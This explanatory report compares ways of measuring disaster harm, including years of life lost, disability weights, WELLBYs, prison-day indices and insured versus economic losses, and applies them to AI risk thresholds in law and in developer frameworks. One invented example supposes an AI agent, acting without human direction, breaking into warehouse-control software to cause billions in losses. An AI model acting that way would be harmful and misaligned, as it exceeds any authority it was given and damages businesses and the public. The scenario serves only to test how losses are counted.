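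Goldstein and Lee valued lives at either $10 million each, regardless of age, or $500,000 per remaining year of life, similar to the figures the federal government uses. The two methods give the same value only when a person who dies loses 20 years of life. Preventing 1.75 million COVID-19 deaths is worth $17.5 trillion by the first method and $10.2 trillion by the second. If those people had been as young as the victims of the 1918 flu, the second method would give about $34 trillion.

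The British Treasury counts years of life, adjusted for health. Its manual for appraising policies, the Green Book, values a quality-adjusted life year at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, according to a 2025 reply by the Treasury minister Lord Livermore (*Cost Benefit Analysis*). The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes the new edition's analytical foundations as consistent with those of earlier editions. HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical plants instead used a single value per death. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* proposes deriving the values of a life, a life-year and a quality-adjusted life year from the same gains in life expectancy, which would at least make them consistent with one another.

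### Whose life expectancy?

With national life tables, 100 deaths at age 40 might count as 3,000 years of life lost in a poor country and 4,500 in a rich one. The Global Burden of Disease study avoids this difference by using one table for all countries.

National life tables come closer to how long the victims would have lived in the conditions they faced. But those conditions include poverty and poor health care, so a national table counts a death for less where people were already worse off. A company could reduce the measured harm from a dangerous plant by moving it to a poorer country. Using the same table for every country removes that incentive, but overstates how many years a safety measure would add where survivors face many other dangers. A shared table is therefore better for comparing the severity of disasters than for forecasting the benefits of prevention.

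Studies of COVID-19 used different life tables to calculate years of life lost. Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues used national tables, while *Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020* used the World Health Organization's standard table for all 37 of its countries. *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 20 countries* tried several tables. Austria lost 107,449 years measured against its own best life expectancy and 132,782 measured against the best in the world, which is 24% more. Belgium had the second-highest death rate of the 20 countries but only the sixth-highest rate of years lost measured against the world's best life expectancy.

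The number of years lost also depends on the date of the life table. Goldstein and Lee used an American table from 1933 for the 1918 influenza because no earlier national one was available, and got 38.8 years per death. Viboud and colleagues used life expectancy in 2000 and got about 50. Part of the difference comes from their slightly lower estimate of the victims' average age, 27 instead of 30.

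### Disasters that kill nearly everyone

The choice of unit matters less as a disaster kills a larger share of the population, because the victims' average age can differ less from the population's. Goldstein and Lee calculate that Americans had an average of 45.8 years left to live in 2020. If a disaster had killed all of them, the loss would have been 45.8 years of life per death.

If a catastrophe killed 90% of a population with an average of 45.8 years of life remaining, the victims would lose between about 41 and 51 years each on average. The upper limit is 45.8 / 0.9, because the victims could not lose more years than the whole population had. The average would be lowest if all the survivors were newborns. If each had 85 years ahead, the survivors would keep 8.5 years per member of the original population, and the victims would lose (45.8 − 8.5) / 0.9, or about 41 years each. The total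 years lost would therefore be 41 to 51 times the death toll, so the two units would rarely rank such disasters differently. In a small disaster, the average loss can be anywhere from almost zero to about 85 years.

Neither unit counts people who would have been born later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the death tolls are 7.92 billion and 8 billion, a difference of 1%, and the difference in lost years is about as small. Parfit thought the second war was far worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants. Someone who agrees needs a separate rule for extinction, whichever unit they choose. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts has no such rule and puts an existential threat to humanity on the same level as a million deaths.

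### What an AI threshold would gain or lose

Multiplying the 50 people in California's law by the average of 45.8 years gives a threshold of about 2,300 years. An AI failure that killed 100 nursing-home residents with eight years left each would count as 800 years and fall below it. An attack that killed 31 children with 75 years left each would count as 2,325 years and exceed it. Someone who believes that a longer loss is a greater loss can accept this, but after 2003 it is hard to imagine a legislature voting for it. Courts would also have to decide which life table applies, and serious injuries would no longer count unless the legislature used the full DALY.

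The larger difficulty is that a threshold has to be applied before anyone knows who the victims are. A developer with no information about their ages can only assign each victim the population's average of 45.8 years of life lost. This multiplies both the estimates and the limits by 45.8, so every decision stays the same.

Even for influenza, the ages of a pandemic's victims are hard to predict. *Age-specific mortality patterns across influenza pandemics* (Steele, Tilstra and colleagues, 2026) examined deaths from all causes in 48 populations. Excess death rates peaked among young adults in every population with data for 1918, but in none during the pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009. For an engineered virus, there would be no past pandemics to base a prediction on.

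The victims' ages also add much less uncertainty than the number of deaths. Righetti's typical engineered epidemic kills 2.5 million people, which amounts to about 29 million lost years if the victims' ages resemble those of COVID-19 victims and 97 million if they resemble those of 1918 flu victims. These figures differ by a factor of 3.3, while the 90% range for his estimate of expected deaths with AI assistance spans a factor of about 250.

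*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, starts its six levels of harm at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Each level starts at least 20 times as high as the one below, so a threefold difference in years of life lost per death would seldom move an event to another level. Raman and colleagues suggest a finer scale in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with steps such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths, and there the same difference would move events more often. They expect that measuring "quality of life" instead of lives lost could significantly change people's appetite for risk. Switching only to years of life lost probably would not have that effect for fatal disasters with unknown victims.

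F-N limits would be harder to convert to years of life lost. The British criterion came from a judgement about deaths at Canvey Island, and nobody has made a similar judgement about years. Records of early epidemics also rarely include the victims' ages, so a curve in years would rest on even less data.

Years of life lost are more useful when the people at risk are known, as with software that allocates intensive-care beds or a chatbot popular with teenagers. A regulator comparing safety measures for those two products can learn from the ages as well as the death toll, and can look at both figures, as Graham advises. Deaths are the more practical unit for a legal threshold, but that is a judgement about what can be foreseen and what is workable, and people who think the young lose more by dying may still be right.

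Recording victims' ages takes little effort if incident reports include them from the start. In 2009 the final American death statistics were two to three years away, so Viboud and colleagues had to infer the ages of up to 44,100 victims from 468 confirmed cases.

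## Could disability weights be a model for non-fatal AI harms?

Disability weights measure harm to survivors, which counts of deaths and years of life lost leave out. They already apply to any injury or illness that an AI system causes, and British officials have extended them to the distress of crime victims. They do not work for harms that are not an individual's condition, such as damage to trust in elections.

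### Injuries and illness

A disability weight is assigned to a health condition regardless of its cause. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, or a robot crushes a worker's hand, an analyst can look up the weight for the resulting condition and calculate the healthy years lost. A moderate episode of depression also has the same weight whether it follows a bereavement or months of conversation with a chatbot. It is much harder to show that the chatbot caused the depression, and disability weights don't help with that.

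Safety managers often use something simpler, a fixed number of injuries that equals one death. Britain's railways add up "fatalities and weighted injuries", using weights that the industry's safety body lists in RSSB's *GB mainline railway*:

| Injury | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|
| "Specified" injury to a worker on duty, such as an amputation or a broken arm | 8 |
| Injury that sends a passenger or bystander to hospital from the scene | 40 |
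| Injury or shock that keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days | 100 |
| Any lesser injury, or any other case of shock | 1,000 |

Fifty-one serious injuries are enough to cross the threshold in the American state laws on frontier AI. By the railway weights, 51 specified injuries equal 6.4 deaths and 51 hospital cases equal 1.3, and it would take 400 specified injuries to equal 50 deaths.

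A legislature could write a weight like this into law. The European railways' rate, which counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death, comes from a Commission decision of June 2009, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*. If California used that rate, 51 serious injuries would count as about five deaths, while 45 deaths and 60 serious injuries would count as 51 deaths and exceed the limit.

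Fixed weights are quick to apply because nobody has to estimate how long an injury will last, but they depend heavily on how the categories are defined. The British rail industry changed both its categories and its weights on 21 January 2021, mainly to match newer accident-reporting rules, as RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021) explains. A passenger who lost a leg used to count as a tenth of a death and now counts as a fortieth, while a track worker with the same injury counts as an eighth. An unhurt passenger who saw someone die went from a 200th of a death to a 1,000th. A company can tolerate these inconsistencies if it only compares one year with the next, but a legal threshold would effectively change whenever someone redefined a category.

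### Four premises, and fraud as a first test

Giving a disability weight to a new kind of harm depends on four conditions, all of which a broken leg meets. An analyst must be able to describe the harm as a state of one person. The state must have a duration, since the calculation multiplies the weight by time. Survey respondents must be able to compare it with other states, and the losses of different people must add up to a meaningful total.

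Fraud is a less obvious case, because the victim loses money rather than health. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, values the distress separately from the money. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*. For each injury or emotion that a crime can cause, they multiply the share of victims who suffer it by its disability weight, its duration in years and £70,000, the British value of a year in full health. The weights come from the 2013 global study by Salomon and colleagues, and most of the shares come from a large household survey of crime.

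Anxiety after a violent crime, for instance, has a weight of 0.133 and lasts three years, which costs the victim about £27,500 after a small discount for the later years. A broken bone costs £830, and a homicide £2.2 million for 42 lost years. By this method a broken bone is about a 2,700th of a death, whereas the railway counts a track worker's broken arm as an eighth. The gap is partly because the railway puts fractures in the same category as amputations and blindness, which last for life.

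The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* estimates the average emotional harm of a fraud against an individual at £613, on top of an average financial loss of £1,008. With over three million frauds a year in England and Wales, the emotional harm totals £1.9 billion. That is about the value the ministry places on the lives lost in 870 homicides, although the two estimates use prices from different years. None of this emotional harm would appear in a count of deaths and serious injuries.

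The total depends heavily on choices that have little to do with fraud. The Home Office could put a value only on fear, depression and anxiety, so the total excludes shame and anger. Haslam and colleagues give depression a weight of 0.145, well under half the global weight for a moderate episode. They also assume depression and anxiety last two months after a non-violent crime. The Police Foundation's *The human cost of fraud* reports that nearly one in five of the victims who answered a survey said the fraud had significantly affected their daily life, and that some had symptoms for months or even years. Victims who answer such surveys may be the worst affected, but if anxiety typically lasted a year, its cost per sufferer would be six times as high.

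The fraud estimate satisfies the first premise only because the ministry replaced "being defrauded" with the emotions that follow. The same substitution works for some of the harms people fear from AI.

### Extortion with intimate images

With current image generators, a criminal can turn an ordinary photograph into a fake sexual image and threaten to send it to the victim's family unless the victim pays. Suppose 1,000 people suffer this in a year. The shares of victims in the table are invented, but the weights and durations are those Haslam and colleagues use for "semi-violent" crimes, a group that includes robbery and sexual offences other than rape.

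| Effect | Share of victims | Weight | Duration in years | Healthy years lost per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 50% | 0.030 | 1.25 | 18.8 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 30% | 0.133 | 1.58 | 63.0 |
| Depression | 20% | 0.145 | 0.58 | 16.8 |
| Total | | | | 98.6 |

The loss is about 99 years of healthy life, slightly more than the loss from two homicides. At £70,000 per year of healthy life, that is £6,900 per victim. This is plausible, since the Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) gives an average of £4,210 for the physical and emotional harm of a sexual offence other than rape.

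All four premises hold reasonably well for victims' fear and anxiety. These are states of one person, with a beginning and usually an end. Respondents in the global surveys have already compared anxiety and depression with other conditions. Each victim's suffering is separate, so the analyst can add it up.

Duration is the weakest of the four. For the same victims and images, the total falls to 30 years if an analyst groups the crime with fraud, as non-violent, and rises to 167 if the analyst groups it with violent crime. The durations also come largely from research published in 2005, before anyone could be extorted with a computer-generated picture, and an image that stays online may bring the fear back long after the extortion stops.

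The number of victims who kill themselves is also uncertain. One suicide by a teenager with 70 years left to live would add 70 years to the total, more than all the anxiety in the table adds. An analyst who left out suicides because they were too few to show up in a survey could miss nearly half the harm.

The calculation omits some things by design. Haslam and colleagues leave out the fear felt by victims' relatives for lack of data. The calculation also leaves out people who never become victims but change their behaviour, such as a pupil who deletes every photograph of herself. Dolan and Peasgood's *Estimating the economic and social costs of the fear of crime* tries to cost this kind of anticipation, dividing it into health losses and other losses. The most awkward case is a victim who never learns that the image exists. The table records no loss for her because she has no symptoms. Better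 data won't satisfy someone who thinks the image wrongs her anyway, because that person is objecting to the first premise.

### Asking people to compare AI harms

Harms without an existing weight would need new surveys. Several studies since 2024 have asked people about AI harms, but most measured how worried people were.

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI on a seven-point scale. They worried most about fake photographs and audio that could manipulate an election, with almost 40% "extremely concerned" and another 18% "very concerned". Calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information came second, and robots that look after the elderly were near the bottom. Concern reflects both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it seems, so a common nuisance can outrank a rare disaster.

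Letting people name their own fears has a similar drawback. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 people, chosen to represent the American population, what they feared from AI. Lost jobs came up 144 times, misinformation 55 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times and loss of privacy 17 times. These counts show which fears came to mind most often, but a harm mentioned 17 times may be worse than one mentioned 144 times.

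*Particip-AI* (2024) came closer to measuring severity by matching each point on its harm scale to a familiar crime: jaywalking, theft, arson or terrorism. These crimes give respondents a shared reference, but the scale doesn't show how many thefts equal one act of arson, and "terrorism" could mean a bomb that kills nobody or one that kills thousands.

The best match for the method behind disability weights is *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), a study of students. It set six concerns about AI (privacy, autonomy, fairness, accuracy, transparency and the effect on learning) against one another in all 15 possible pairs, and asked which of each pair worried the student more. The researchers analysed the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a strength s and assumes that people choose item i over item j with probability

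s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

If three-quarters of students choose privacy over accuracy, privacy has three times the strength of accuracy. As in the global health surveys, the distances between items are calculated from how often respondents disagree. But the students compared worries, so the scale has no point that corresponds to death or any illness.

Expert panels face the same difficulty. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate AI risks from 1 to 5, with each level defined separately for ten areas of harm. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49, although the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. False information was also among the top five.

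However, the same level does not represent equal harm in every area. The upper end of "substantial" harm is 99 casualties or $100 million, which implies about $1 million per casualty, ten times the rate at the threshold for "catastrophic" harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths at its assigned level.

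One way to avoid the problem is to use only the order of severity levels, not the distances between them. *AI Harmonics* (2025) does this, and its ranking of harm categories hardly changed when the researchers swapped neighbouring severity levels at random, up to five times. This may mean that the ranking is robust, or that severity has little influence on it. In either case, a regulator cannot use the order alone to decide whether preventing ten lesser harms is better than preventing one greater harm.

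To produce true disability weights for AI harms, a survey would have to ask respondents to compare victims of those harms with people who have known illnesses. It makes little sense to ask whether someone who lost a job to a biased algorithm is healthier than someone with a broken leg. Asking who is worse off would measure wellbeing rather than health, so the answers would not fit on the existing scale.

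### Discrimination, privacy and elections

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, sorts these harms into five categories, including unequal allocation of opportunities, harms between individuals and harms to social systems. The first premise fits a harm less well the further that harm is from something that happens to one person.

Disability weights could capture only part of the harm of discrimination. Suppose one company's hiring software wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants at random, and another's wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants because they are women. Both groups may lose the same income and feel equally discouraged, at least if they never learn the reason. Only the second case is discrimination, which depends on how people are treated relative to others, but a weight for each rejected applicant would give the two companies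 the same score.

Loss of privacy often has no symptoms, since a person whose messages a company secretly reads may feel well. When people do perceive a harm, they disagree about its size. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) found that perceptions of privacy harm varied in complicated ways between demographic groups, and suggested that history and personal experience might explain the differences. An average weight would hide how perceptions differ among the groups with the most reason to fear surveillance.

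Damage to trust in elections meets none of the premises behind disability weights. Suppose a fake recording of an official admitting to fraud reaches ten million people a week before a vote. An analyst could treat the result as a month of fear, using the Home Office's weight of 0.03. The loss would be 10,000,000 × 0.03 / 12 = 25,000 years of healthy life, equal to the loss from about 590 homicides.

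The number is easy to produce, but it measures only the voters' fear, which is a small part of the harm. The main harm is that the losers may not accept the result and the winner may have no right to govern. A skilful forgery that alarmed nobody would score zero, even if it changed who won. A clumsy one that caused widespread alarm would score 25,000, even if journalists exposed it within hours and it had no effect on the vote.

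The harm doesn't have a single duration to multiply a disability weight by, either. The fear may fade in a month, but distrust can last through several elections, and laws passed by a wrongly elected government may stay in force for decades. Respondents would also struggle to compare the harm with a broken leg, because each would imagine a different political future.

Adding up people's losses of trust in an election also fails because the effect depends on how the losses combine. If ten million people each lose a tenth of their trust in the count, the total is the same as if one million lose all of it, but the first may have no visible effect, while the second could lead to mass protests by people who refuse to recognise the government. This makes adding up harder to justify for elections than for harms to individuals, and even there *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) argues that summing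 each person's harm, weighted by its probability, is not always appropriate.

### Prison days and life satisfaction

Two other units also apply to harms that are not illnesses, the first of which comes from policing. In *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016), Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud objected to counting all crimes as equal and proposed weighting each offence by the number of days in prison that official sentencing guidelines give as a starting point. In England and Wales, the starting point for homicide is 15 years, so it scores 5,475. The index covers around 700 offences.

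The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that the index uses the starting point for a sentence, which depends on the crime. The index does not use the sentences courts hand down because those depend heavily on the offender's record.

The main advantage of an index based on sentencing guidelines is that it can score AI harms that no doctor could diagnose. It can score election interference, for example, if the guidelines give a starting point for that offence, and public bodies have already set the weights. But sentences also punish bad intentions, so a murder scores higher than a death caused by carelessness. An AI failure that killed 50 people would score nothing if no one broke the law. A forged recording that counts as one offence would score the same whether it reached a thousand voters or ten million.

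The prison scale also compresses differences between the most serious crimes. An offence with a five-year starting point scores a third as much as a homicide. Haslam and colleagues estimate that rape, the most costly non-fatal crime, costs £48,000, about a seventieth of the cost of a homicide. The ratios differ partly because the cost estimates undervalue rape and partly because a prison term cannot be much longer than a life.

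The second unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines it as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The British Treasury issued its first guidance on valuing wellbeing in July 2021 (Hey, 2021, *Summary of HM Treasury's Green Book*). The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000 (range from HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*).

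HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the lower value, £10,000 a point, is meant to be consistent with what the Treasury pays for health. At that value, a year in full health is worth about seven points, so an analyst can convert between the two units.

Life satisfaction can fall after a lost job or an insult as well as an illness. If the 100 women whom the hiring software rejected each reported half a point less satisfaction for two years, the loss would be 100 WELLBYs, or £1.3 million. But if the 100 applicants whom the other company rejected at random reported the same fall, their loss would be the same, so WELLBYs still don't measure what is wrong with discrimination. They also give a low score to injustices that people have learned to live with.

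A more practical limit is that surveys would struggle to detect a small loss spread across many people. Suppose the fake recording in the election case lowered the satisfaction of 50 million adults by a hundredth of a point for a year. The loss would be 500,000 WELLBYs, worth £6.5 billion. If people's answers have a standard deviation of two points, the average from a survey of 10,000 people has a standard error of 0.02, twice the effect. Researchers would need at least 160,000 respondents to detect the fall. Prices, jobs and the weather would also change people's satisfaction over the same year, so nobody could say how much of the fall came from the recording.

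## Which losses belong in a disaster's dollar figure?

The choice of which losses to count can change a disaster's dollar total severalfold. Money still looks like an easier unit than a disability weight, because many losses already have a price. OpenAI's framework and the state laws on frontier AI all pair a casualty threshold with a dollar threshold.

In January 2025 wildfires burned parts of Los Angeles. *Climate change presses on* (2026), a yearly review by the German reinsurer Munich Re (a company that insures insurers), puts the economic loss, meaning all the damage regardless of who bears it, at around $53 billion. It puts the insured loss, the part that insurers pay, at roughly $40 billion. AccuWeather, an American forecasting company, estimated the "total damage and economic loss" from the same fires at $250 billion to $275 billion.

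Much of the gap between $53 billion and AccuWeather's figure is indirect loss. Direct loss is physical damage, such as burned houses and cars. Indirect loss is the output and income lost afterwards, such as the wages of a gardener whose clients have moved away. AccuWeather also counted long-term medical costs. Outsiders can't easily check its total, but the items on its list are real losses. An insurer paying claims still needs the $40 billion figure, while a city planning its rebuilding needs something closer to $53 billion.

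### A factory and its output

A factory is a stock, measured at one moment, while its output is a flow, measured over a period. Adding the factory's full value to the full value of its lost output counts the same loss twice, because the factory is valuable only for what it will produce.

Suppose a factory earns £10 million after costs at the end of every year, forever. At an interest rate of 10%, it is worth £10 million / 0.10 = £100 million, since that sum in a bank would earn the same income. If a fire destroys the factory and nobody rebuilds it, the owner has lost £100 million. An accountant can describe the loss as a building worth £100 million or as future income worth £100 million today, but adding the two to get £200 million counts the same loss twice.

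Some lost income does belong in the total if the owner rebuilds. Suppose the owner pays builders £100 million at once and the factory reopens a year later. The owner also loses a year's income, worth 10 / 1.1 = £9.1 million today, so the loss is £109.1 million. If the builders accept payment at the end of the year, the £100 million earns interest in the meantime, which makes up for the missing income. The loss is then (100 + 10) / 1.1 = £100 million.

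Losses can also be counted twice along a supply chain. A carmaker may sell a car for £50,000 after buying £35,000 of parts. If production stops, the carmaker loses a £50,000 sale and its suppliers lose £35,000 of sales, but the country loses at most £50,000 of output, because the price of the car includes the parts. Statisticians avoid this by counting value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms.

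One firm's lost sales may also be another's gain. When a cyberattack stops a shop's online orders, many of its customers buy from a rival instead. The shop loses all of those sales, but the country loses only the sales that nobody else made, plus the extra trouble for customers. If the rival is abroad, the country loses the sale but the world doesn't. A loss figure therefore needs a boundary (a firm, an industry, a country or the world) before anyone can judge whether it is right.

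### Who counts what

In the 1970s, the United Nations' commission for Latin America began developing a standard method for assessing disaster costs, and the World Bank later adopted a version of it. Assessors add "damage", which is the cost of replacing destroyed physical assets, to "losses", which are changes in flows, such as missed harvests and higher running costs, until recovery is complete. This end date prevents most double counting, because a ruined factory's lost output counts only until it reopens. Assessors estimate the effect on gross domestic product (GDP) separately and do not add it, since it reflects the same losses.

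That method suits a government that needs to know what recovery will cost. EM-DAT, a database at the University of Louvain in Belgium, is for researchers who compare disasters. It includes an event if at least ten people die or 100 are affected, or if the government declares an emergency or asks for international help. These criteria include disasters that cause little insured loss. But many entries have no dollar figure, and a total of the recorded losses counts those entries as zero.

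Swiss Re, another large reinsurer, defines its terms in *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (Swiss Re Institute, 2026). An event qualifies if it leaves at least 20 people dead or missing, 50 injured or 2,000 homeless, or if it causes an economic loss above $136.3 million or an insured loss above a limit that depends on the type of event. Economic loss covers damage to things such as buildings and vehicles, plus business interruption caused directly by that damage. It excludes suppliers' lost earnings, shortfalls in GDP and harm to quality of life. The insured total omits liability and life insurance, and Swiss Re Institute acknowledges that leaving out liability understates the cost of man-made disasters.

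Three companies' totals for losses from natural disasters in 2025 are similar in the share that was insured but differ more in dollars. Aon, an insurance broker, published the highest total in *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century* (2026).

| Company | Economic loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re Institute | $220 billion | $107 billion | 49% |
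| Munich Re | $224 billion | $108 billion | 48% |
| Aon | $260 billion | $127 billion | 49% |

Aon's economic loss figure is 18% higher than Swiss Re Institute's for the same year. The two companies' figures are close for 2025 but were further apart for 2024, at $327 billion and $368 billion. Swiss Re Institute warns that economic losses from different sources are not directly comparable and show only the general order of magnitude.

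The insured share of disaster losses in 2025 was the highest Swiss Re Institute has recorded, because so much of the damage happened in well-insured parts of the United States. In the first half of 2026 it was about 39%, or $44 billion out of nearly $112 billion, according to Munich Re's *Lower losses, growing risks* (2026). Because this share varies, multiplying an insured loss by a fixed factor doesn't give a reliable estimate of the economic loss.

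Munich Re leaves heatwaves and droughts out of its figures worldwide. Heat can slow a whole economy while leaving the buildings intact, so an account that starts from damaged property is likely to miss most of the heat's cost. Software failures can also slow an economy without damaging buildings.

### Three digital disasters

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine and wiped computers around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed the figure to *Wired*, but the White House did not publish a breakdown. Property Claim Services, which collects loss data from insurers, put the insured loss at more than $3 billion. Most of that came from policies not designed for cyberattacks.

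The insured figure was in doubt for years. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that covered damage to data and software. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures companies against technology outages, modelled the direct loss to the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of this, because companies bear a large first part of such losses themselves and their policies cap the payout on the rest. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million,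 but some of its passengers presumably flew with other airlines, so those airlines gained part of what Delta lost.

In August 2025 a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped its factories for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit funded by insurers, estimated the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists business interruption, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and supply chain interruption among the components. Lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers accounted for the vast majority of the estimate.

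The centre had no confirmed operational data from JLR, so it worked from public financial data, sales volumes and supplier data, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025). The estimate excluded any ransom and assumed that JLR would not fully recover until January 2026 (Retail Systems, *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*). It also counted only losses in Britain, although production stopped worldwide.

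JLR's accounts for the quarter to September recorded £196 million in costs from the attack, about a tenth of the centre's figure. The two figures are compatible because a company's spending on specialists and repairs doesn't include its unsold cars or its suppliers' idle factories. Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, thinks even £1.9 billion may be a small fraction of the total, because rivals might exploit stolen trade secrets for years.

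Insurers probably paid very little of the loss from the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). *JLR Attack Reveals Auto Industry Cybersecurity Risks* (MSCI, 2025) cites reports that JLR had no cyber insurance. Its suppliers may have had some, but *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025) quotes the Cyber Monitoring Centre's warning that policies typically cover the failure of a supplier and may exclude disruption at an important customer, which is what JLR's suppliers faced.

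| Event | Economic estimate | Whose losses | Insured estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | Victims worldwide | Over $3 billion, about 30% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 except Microsoft | $0.5–1.1 billion, 10–20% |
| JLR, 2025 | £1.9 billion | Organisations in Britain | Probably close to nothing |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | $53 billion | The fire area | $40 billion, about 75% |

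The economic estimates can't be ranked because each covers a different group of victims. The insured shares contrast more clearly. Insurers paid for most of the damage in Los Angeles, where the loss was mainly buildings, but for a much smaller share when the loss was mainly time.

### Grading cyber events from one to five

The Cyber Monitoring Centre also rated the JLR attack as category 3 on its five-point scale, which it modelled on hurricane scales. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) explains that the idea came from insurers who could price everyday attacks but not one that hits thousands of customers at once. With a public scale, a policy could exclude category 5 events, much as it might exclude a pandemic.

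The CMC's category for a cyber incident depends on the cost to Britain and the number of organisations that lose at least £1,000. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), the cost includes business interruption, incident response and extortion but excludes regulatory fines and apology payments. Category 5, the highest, requires a cost above £5 billion and more than 136,000 affected organisations, roughly 2.5% of British businesses. On that description, an attack that cost £20 billion but affected only 5,000 organisations would not reach Category 5. The JLR attack affected just over 5,000, and a garage that lost £1,000 counted the same towards that number as JLR did.

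SC Media UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity* reports that the centre considers only events that could cost more than £100 million and affect several organisations. In a 2024 trial, it put the CrowdStrike outage in category 3 and the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, in category 2. The MOVEit attack exposed the personal data of around 64 million people worldwide, according to Computer Weekly, but this did not affect its category because the scale measures what organisations lose.

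The government's National Cyber Security Centre grades incidents by their consequences. In its *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, the top category covers attacks that disrupt essential services for a sustained period or affect national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. An attack that closed hospitals, killed patients and cost £50 million could reach this category but fall below the loss the Cyber Monitoring Centre requires for a rating.

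The dollar figure also depends on which attacks count as one event. After attacks on several British retailers in spring 2025, the centre grouped Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one category 2 event that cost £270 million to £440 million. It left out Harrods, which was attacked at about the same time. The same question arises under the American state laws, which refer to a "single incident". Three attacks that each destroyed $400 million of property would exceed $1 billion only if a court treated them as one incident, and the laws don't make clear whether a shared attacker or a shared AI model is enough for that.

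### One AI attack, two thresholds

Suppose an AI agent, acting without human direction, breaks into a company whose software runs refrigerated warehouses for American grocers, and the warehouses stop operating for two weeks. All figures in this example are invented.

| Loss | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Ruined cooling equipment and servers | 100 |
| Spoiled food | 250 |
| Restoring wiped data and software | 450 |
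| Money moved to unknown accounts | 300 |
| Income the warehouses lost | 900 |
| Income the grocers lost | 1,400 |
| Total | 3,400 |

The state threshold is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. If property means only physical things, the attack caused $350 million of damage, well short of the threshold. If a court also treats the wiped data as damaged property and the missing money as lost property, the total is $1.1 billion and the attack qualifies. Adding only the data brings the total to $800 million, and adding only the money brings it to $650 million, so the court would have to count both. Courts have disagreed in insurance cases over whether lost data counts as property damage, so a developer could not be sure in advance whether the attack would qualify.

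The attack passes a threshold of $1 billion in economic damage on any reasonable count. If $1 billion of the lost income went to rival grocers or came back when customers restocked later, the loss falls from $3.4 billion to $2.4 billion. An economist might also subtract the stolen $300 million, since somebody now has it, which leaves $2.1 billion. If OpenAI's much higher threshold begins at $200 billion, the attack would need to be about 59 times larger to reach it, even counting the full $3.4 billion.

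It is easier to prove that losses have crossed a threshold based on property, because equipment and food have invoices, while lost income depends on what would have happened without the attack. But in this example two-thirds of the gross loss is income, and in the JLR attack nearly all of the loss was lost output. A legislature that wants a dollar threshold to cover cyberattacks could keep much of that certainty by listing what counts, such as physical damage, the cost of restoring data, and victims' lost income up to a fixed date.

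### The end date and the price level

The end date of a loss estimate matters because losses can shrink or grow over time. JLR's factories were shut for almost a month. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’* mentions industry discussions of running them at 120% of previous capacity for three months afterwards. The extra 20% would total 0.6 of a month's output, enough to recover over half of a one-month stoppage if buyers were willing to wait. An estimate that stopped at the end of September would leave out this recovery, and one that ran for five years might also include the damage from stolen designs.

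GDP is a poor substitute for deciding which losses to count, because it includes spending on rebuilding and can rise after an earthquake that has left a country poorer.

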